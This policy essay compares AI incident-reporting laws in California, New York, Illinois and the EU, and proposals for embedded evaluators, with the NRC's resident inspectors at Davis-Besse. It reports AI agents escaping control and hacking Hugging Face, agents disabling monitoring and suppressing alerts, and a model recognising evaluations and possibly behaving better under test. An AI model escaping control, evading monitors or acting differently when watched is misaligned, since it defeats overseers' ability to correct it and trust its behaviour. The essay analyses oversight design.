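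Illinois' test is stricter because the reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so managers can't delay the deadline by putting off a conclusion. New York uses the same test but also allows 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, and a company might argue that the later date applies. Under either law, somebody still has to decide whether what the May team knew and what the on-call staff knew together amount to a belief held by the company. A legislature could reduce this doubt by starting the reporting period when any employee responsible for safety learns the relevant facts, which would also give companies a strong reason to make staff escalate quickly.

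California and Illinois define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model counts whether or not the company releases it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, limits the act to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The research prototype that made up about 95% of the agents would fall outside the act if OpenAI built and ran it entirely outside the state.

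The European duties apply once a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a broader view, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. No court has ruled on this reading.

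The Commission might also have a narrower argument, because the other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. If that model's part in the attack was enough, the code's five days would have run from about 20 July to 25 July. OpenAI seems to have told the Commission before that deadline. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before disclosing their incidents publicly, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But the five days would have started too late to prevent the attack, because they start only once the model is known to have been involved in an incident.

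### Lawyers, false alarms and trade secrets

Even a timely report may contain very little. The American laws require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in the reporting forms, whether the event involved internal use. A lawyer could meet these requirements in a few accurate sentences that give officials no reason to ask anything further.

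The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who honestly repeats a filtered report may therefore not violate them. The executive still has some reason to check the report, because ignoring an obvious warning would be hard to defend as reasonable. New York's first version went further and prohibited companies from knowingly making misleading omissions. The final versions of all three laws say that a company "may" amend a report when it learns more, so it has no clear duty to correct a first account that turned out to be too mild.

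Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, which record what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Officials could then check what happened instead of relying on a lawyer's summary. But published traces might teach people how to carry out an attack, so sending them confidentially to a regulator would be safer.

Companies may also report every odd event to protect themselves, causing officials to miss the serious ones. Short deadlines make this more likely, because staff have to report before they understand what happened. Under the present definitions, though, I expect too few reports to be the bigger problem. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and few of those cases may have met the legal threshold for reporting. Even if the law covered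 all such cases, a handful of trained staff could read 80 short reports.

Companies also fear losing trade secrets. The state laws let them redact the documents they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. These protections should be enough for most secrets, but the exemption also means that an outsider who knows about something missing from a report will never see that report. California's first annual summary of incidents, due from 1 January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated.

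A constitutional challenge is still possible. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with that law, but Bahrad Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, warns that companies could raise the same arguments against other transparency laws. The trade-secret argument looks weaker against a law that requires confidential reports to a government office than against one that requires public reports.

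### What officials can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports and pass them to other authorities, but SB 53 does not give it the power to inspect a company or stop a test. If OpenAI had reported the break-in on 8 July, an official would have needed the expertise to understand the danger and then had to find another authority willing to act within three days. The main benefit might have come earlier, inside OpenAI, because whoever wrote the report would have had to ask several teams what they knew.

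New York is creating a specialist office that can write new rules, including rules requiring more information after an incident. Large developers will pay the office's costs, and Illinois will also charge developers for running its scheme. The European AI Office has recently added 38 staff. It can demand documents, interview employees and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself.

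The American laws set fines that are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and much less for OpenAI or Anthropic. The fine alone would not persuade a company to report something that might delay a profitable release, though a public finding that it had misled a state might do more.

### Enforcement in 2026

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit is California's most prominent case over the incident, and it does not rest on SB 53's reporting rules. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI spokesperson Drew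 Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Before suing OpenAI, the state tried to get the details through a formal investigation, which Bonta opened in September, and a subpoena served around the end of that month. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports. If the complaint is accurate, the subpoena produced little information that wasn't already public, even though it was backed by a court's authority.

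The complaint also mentions a case that seems closer to SB 53's definition than the Hugging Face attack does. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also filed one with the state.

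Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation. The total would be $200,000 if each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, but a court might count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and to secure and monitor its tests. No court has ruled on the allegations.

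OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to make AI companies monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. But monitoring would only inform the company doing it. To make sure the state also heard about such conduct, legislators would have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

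In August, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of staff who had raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. With the names, investigators could question engineers directly instead of relying on the company's summary. But employees who spoke up in confidence may not want their employer compiling a list of them, and others may keep quiet next time. Asking staff to come forward confidentially would carry less risk, though it would probably reach fewer of them.

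The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, four weeks after its new powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

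OpenAI's report to the Commission about the German wiki shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a company has met a deadline. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the Commission's spokesman said that such reports must be accurate and faithful, but he did not disclose the date of this one. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only when researchers were about to publish it.

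Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that by early December the Commission was planning to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

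## Inspectors and testers with their own access

A regulator can send its own staff to look instead of depending on a company's reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept inspectors at nuclear plants since the 1970s, and some AI companies let government testers examine their models. What these inspectors and testers find doesn't have to pass through the company's managers. But the inspectors report to managers at the regulator, who can also filter information.

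### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), every American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, government employees who work at the plant, and there were about 150 of them in 2022. They watch tests and repairs, read the control room's logbook, check that the operator has fixed known problems and hear safety concerns from its employees. The access rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires operators to give the inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays.

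The NRC keeps its inspectors independent by reassigning them after seven years at most and discouraging them from attending social events with plant staff. They report to an NRC regional office, which reports to headquarters, and the NRC publishes their assessments every quarter. The operator does not employ the inspectors, whereas Boeing paid the staff who checked its designs for the FAA.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

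In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the coolant, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, cites a preliminary NRC estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

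The operator, FirstEnergy, had misled the NRC. In August 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked high-risk plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring and wrote letters arguing that its past inspections showed the reactor was safe. It later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006).

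According to an appeals court ruling that the NRC (2010) attached to a legal filing, an engineer wrote in a first draft that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles during the 2000 shutdown. A colleague doubted the figure, so the engineer changed it to a "majority", and then to 90% when another colleague asked what "majority" meant. But acid deposits had kept the camera out of five of the 18 inspection openings and obscured the view through others.

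A court convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, of concealing facts and making false statements. He argued that the evidence was insufficient, but the appeals court upheld the convictions, with one of its three judges dissenting in part.

### What the inspectors knew

The resident inspectors did not depend on those letters. GAO lists several signs of the leak that they had seen or could see, and gives the reasons nobody pursued them.

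| Sign | What changed | Why it raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained coolant leakage | It rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after a repair in 1999 | The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, but had seldom needed to before | FirstEnergy made the cleaning routine |
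| Clogged radiation monitors | Filters that used to last a month clogged hundreds of times in four years | Inspectors thought FirstEnergy was dealing with the cause |
| Rust-coloured acid on the lid | Photographs showed it during the 2000 shutdown | Inspectors expected FirstEnergy to clean it off before restarting |

The photographs were in an internal FirstEnergy report. The NRC's inspector general, its internal investigator, found that both resident inspectors, and possibly a third inspector, had reviewed the report in April 2000 without recognising its significance. They did not tell their regional managers, so headquarters did not have the report when it decided in November 2001 whether the plant could keep running. Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, lists these findings and accepts that Davis-Besse was an "institutional failure"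 by the NRC.

One inspector told GAO that he did not recall the photographs and would not have thought them important at the time. If the inspector general is right, some NRC staff had seen evidence that cast doubt on FirstEnergy's letters, but the officials judging the letters didn't know about it.

The regional office did receive numerous accounts of leakage and corrosion from the resident inspectors, but it did not send anyone to check whether FirstEnergy had carried out its plan to fix the problems. The manager of the staff who oversaw the lid inspection during the 2000 shutdown said he did not know about the leakage. The region was also short-staffed, and the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant from September 1999 to May 2000, including during that shutdown.

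From spring 2000, a new rule limited NRC inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. The leakage was below the legal limit, so it disappeared from the reports. The plant received the best rating in every category until workers found the hole.

Information also failed to pass down to inspectors. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage to the reactor's lid was preventable. Tests had shown that leaking boric acid could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year, but few NRC staff knew this. At that rate, acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns. An inspector who knew this would have had good reason to worry about rust on the lid.

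The photographs are the clearest case of filtering inside the NRC, and that filtering seems to have been innocent. The regional managers, by contrast, had received the reports of leakage and did not act on them. NRC officials told GAO that even a fully informed agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. Better communication would therefore have helped mainly by getting the photographs to a corrosion specialist who could have explained their significance to the managers.

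### Two votes on a shutdown

In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The head of reactor regulation wrote in a covering memo that public safety "cannot be assured" without the inspections. FirstEnergy then offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned, and to take extra precautions until then.

According to the inspector general's report of December 2002, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, between 12 and 16 staff debated the offer for several hours on 28 November. In a first vote, on whether to accept it or issue the order, three people chose the order. The official running the meeting then called a second vote, on whether a nozzle blowout or another serious accident was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was unlikely.

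This narrowed the question, because someone can think an accident in the next six weeks unlikely and still believe that the plant should shut. The three dissenters told the head of reactor regulation that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. He then told the commissioners that the staff and FirstEnergy had reached a mutually acceptable resolution. Anyone who heard only that would not have known about the first vote. The NRC kept no record of who attended or how they voted, and took a year to write down its reasons for the decision.

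The inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to save FirstEnergy money, and that the NRC appeared to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. In NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), the five commissioners called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." They said that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that the cracks turned out to be within the predicted range, and that nobody at the meeting knew about the corrosion.

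The last point is a fair warning against hindsight, since the staff were assessing cracked nozzles and had no reason to expect a hole. But only the second vote was unanimous, and the staff did not know about the corrosion partly because their own inspectors had not passed on the report with the photographs.

The NRC now requires resident inspectors to review trends in minor problems twice a year, and it trained managers to seek out minority opinions before risky decisions. It rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant. Inspectors may still struggle to find the right expert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a survey in which only 53% of resident inspectors said they could easily identify whom to ask for technical help at headquarters.

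### Government tests of AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Both depend on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. In late 2024 the two bodies, which then had different names, jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. They published their reports only after the companies had released the models, so outsiders saw the results too late to object to the releases.

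Direct access to a model gives a government evidence that no executive has summarised. In the earlier hypothetical case, a government tester could have found the score of 57 without knowing about the researcher's second run. But the company decides which version to hand over and when. A tester who received only the models meant for release would have missed the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

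A model can also distort the evidence by behaving better when it suspects a test, which makes the results too reassuring. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Records of how staff use the model in their ordinary work would be a useful check, but outside testers seldom see them.

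The American centre also has a weak legal basis. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a future administration could presumably reshape it again. In June 2026 the White House issued an order asking for early access to models, and a draft House bill proposed $100 million a year for the centre. OpenAI also wants a stronger centre, but as part of a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

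Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences, and that a process designed with the companies under review is not independent. The review does lack power, but a test can still matter if its results reach someone who can act on them, such as a director or a state attorney general.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

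An embedded evaluator works inside a company, much as a resident inspector does, and can see systems and talk to staff between releases. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it was "committed to embedding external assessors" and was finalising contracts with them, according to Financial Express. The pilot OpenAI announced later that month went further than METR's six-day visit in the summer, but the company still sets the terms by contract.

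The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block dangerous models, so evaluators who found a serious problem could report it to an agency with the power to act. The Act is only a discussion draft, and in early December it had one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

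Other proposals give the job to different people.

| Arrangement | Who evaluates | Basis for access | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US testing bodies | Government staff | Companies' cooperation | Operating |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Independent organisations | Contract with OpenAI | Pilot completed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Law | Discussion draft |
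| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators whom developers may pay | Law | Pitched to Congress in October |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | A programme in the Department of Energy | Law | Not passed |

Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. These evaluators, like Illinois' auditors, might be lenient with a developer that could replace them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill avoids this by using a government programme. The programme would be entitled to a developer's code, training data and model weights, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

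Government employees, like internal auditors, can become too close to a company. Rotating them often reduces this risk but loses local knowledge. At Davis-Besse, only someone who knew that the air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998 would have found 28 cleanings strange. An AI company changes much faster than a nuclear plant, so seven years in one post is probably too long. Overlapping terms would let an experienced evaluator brief each newcomer.

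Companies also have good reasons to worry about leaks and theft. Letting evaluators inspect model weights only on the company's own machines would reduce that risk. The US Constitution may limit how much access a law can require. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the access rules in Anthropic's draft conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Nuclear operators must admit inspectors because they hold a federal licence, which AI developers do not need.

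Money is a smaller obstacle. If the government placed ten evaluators in each of six companies, at $500,000 a year per evaluator, it would spend $30 million a year, less than a third of the annual budget that the draft House bill proposes for the American centre. For comparison, the shutdown of Davis-Besse and the preparations to restart it cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

Finding 60 suitable people would be harder, because the companies want to hire the same experts. NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* offers inspectors a special pay scale and a bonus for staying, and an AI regulator would probably need to offer more. It would also have to assign evaluators to work that fits their experience. A former NRC instructor recalled teaching a new recruit about one type of reactor after the recruit had spent 30 years working on the other type.

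An evaluator at OpenAI in late May 2026 could have seen the agents' message board without waiting for the company to report it. But they might have dismissed it as a curiosity, as the NRC's inspectors dismissed the rust. Evaluators would need specialists they could call directly, and a duty to log small oddities as well as serious incidents.

The regulator would also have to compare the inspectors' notes with what the company reports. FirstEnergy's employees sent false letters to the regulator's headquarters even though inspectors worked at the plant and could read its internal reports. An inspector's presence deters false reporting only if the company expects somebody to check its letters against what the inspector has seen.
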